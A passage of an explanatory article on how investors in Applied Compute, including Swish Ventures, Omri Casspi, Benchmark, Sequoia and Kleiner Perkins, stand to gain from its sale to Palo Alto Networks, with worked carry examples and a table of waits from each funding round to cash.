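A manager can earn much less carry on a successful investment through a fund than through an SPV. An SPV's manager earns carry whenever the one company it holds does well, while a fund holds many companies and its manager often earns carry only on the profit of the whole fund. Suppose a fund put $5 million into each of seven startups, and one returned $36.5 million while the other six returned nothing. The fund would have made $1.5 million on the $35 million it invested, and the carry would be $0.3 million, compared with $6.3 million in an SPV that held only the successful company.

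Investors in the SPV would do much better in this example because they had no money in the six failures. But they would have lost everything if they had picked one of those instead.

The vehicles also have different investors. CTech reports that the seed fund's investors include Sequoia, Israeli and American institutions, and startup founders. Existing Swish backers provided most of the Opportunity Fund's money. Sequoia also invested directly in Applied Compute, so it should gain both from its own shares and through Swish. No report names the SPV's investors.

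Swish has since raised a $250 million third fund, which closed in September 2026 and whose backers include pension funds and universities. Globes does not list this fund among the vehicles that invested in Applied Compute, so its backers probably do not share in this gain unless they also invested in an earlier vehicle.

Casspi should receive much of the carry, since he is Swish's sole managing partner (Globes, *Omri Casspi's Swish Ventures closes $250m fund*, 2026). He may also have invested his own money, since Applied Compute's launch announcement names him and not Swish, though his name could just be shorthand for the firm.

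Globes reports that Swish had backed 20 companies with a combined valuation of more than $60 billion, a figure that covers the whole companies, not just Swish's stakes. A fund's investors gain little from a high valuation until someone buys the shares. The Applied Compute sale would give Swish's investors a return in a form they can sell.

### Other early backers

Benchmark, a venture capital firm, probably has one of the largest gains. Konrad reports that it led the June 2025 round and that Victor Lazarte, then a Benchmark partner, was joining the board. The other investors were Sequoia, Conviction, Hanabi Capital, Definition and Zach Frankel, who invests alone. Konrad reports that the round raised $20 million and Globes reports $17 million, but the difference has little effect on the return.

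Benchmark's stake is not public. The lead investor often supplies at least half of a round. If Benchmark put in $10 million, its shares would be worth about $330 million at the headline price.

Lux Capital, Neo and Elad Gil had invested by the October launch, and all three bought more shares in both 2026 rounds. The later purchases add to their total profit but lower their average return. For example, $5 million invested in October 2025 and another $10 million in November 2026 would be worth $51.5 million, or 3.4 times the total invested, while the October investment alone would return 7.5 times its original value.

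Benchmark and Sequoia are not among the named investors in either 2026 round. If they bought nothing more, their percentage stakes fell, but buying more would not have changed the return on their original money.

Kleiner Perkins, which led the April round, has roughly tripled its money in seven months. In May, the firm argued that most companies are held back less by the quality of AI models than by the difficulty of deploying them, connecting them to private data and keeping up with research. Palo Alto Networks gives a similar reason for expecting demand. None of these firms has disclosed what it expects to make from the sale.

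### Was it a "fast exit"?

An exit lets investors turn their shares in a startup into cash or publicly traded shares. The Hebrew version of the Globes report is headlined *פאלו אלטו מסדרת לעומרי כספי אקזיט מהיר*, or "Palo Alto arranges a fast exit for Omri Casspi" (Vaizberg, 2026). The summary beneath it says only that Casspi "may" enjoy a significant return.

The deal was signed about 17 months after the June 2025 round, but investors get Palo Alto Networks shares only when it closes, and cash only when they sell those shares. If the usual six-month limit on resale applies, the June investors will have waited more than two years for cash.

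| Round | Months to signing | Months to expected closing | Months to first sale on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 17 | 19–22 | 25–28 |
| October 2025 | 13 | 15–18 | 21–24 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 10–13 | 16–19 |
| November 2026 | Less than 1 | 3–6 | 9–12 |

The months run from the first public report of each round, so the actual waits may be a few weeks longer. A lock-up or early registration of the shares would change the last column.

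People who invested through Swish may wait even longer. Once the firm is free to sell its shares, it can sell them and pay out cash, pass them on to its investors, or hold them in the hope of a higher price.

Calculating the yearly return to the signing date, rather than to the date investors receive their cash, can make a deal look much better. An October 2025 investor who made 7.5 times their money in the 13 months to signing would have earned about 545 percent a year. If the same gain takes 24 months to reach them as cash, the return is about 175 percent a year, which is still very high.

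Even with the longer wait, the return can fairly be called fast. Venture-backed startups that get bought often sell five years or more after their first investment, which is why venture funds commonly run for about ten years. Chronosphere had raised its first venture money about six years before Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy it. These times cover only startups that found a buyer, and many never do, so the comparison understates how unusual Applied Compute is.

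The sale could bring Swish's seed fund cash less than three years after Casspi finished raising the fund. If the Opportunity Fund bought in November, it might wait only about nine months, but its return would be much smaller.
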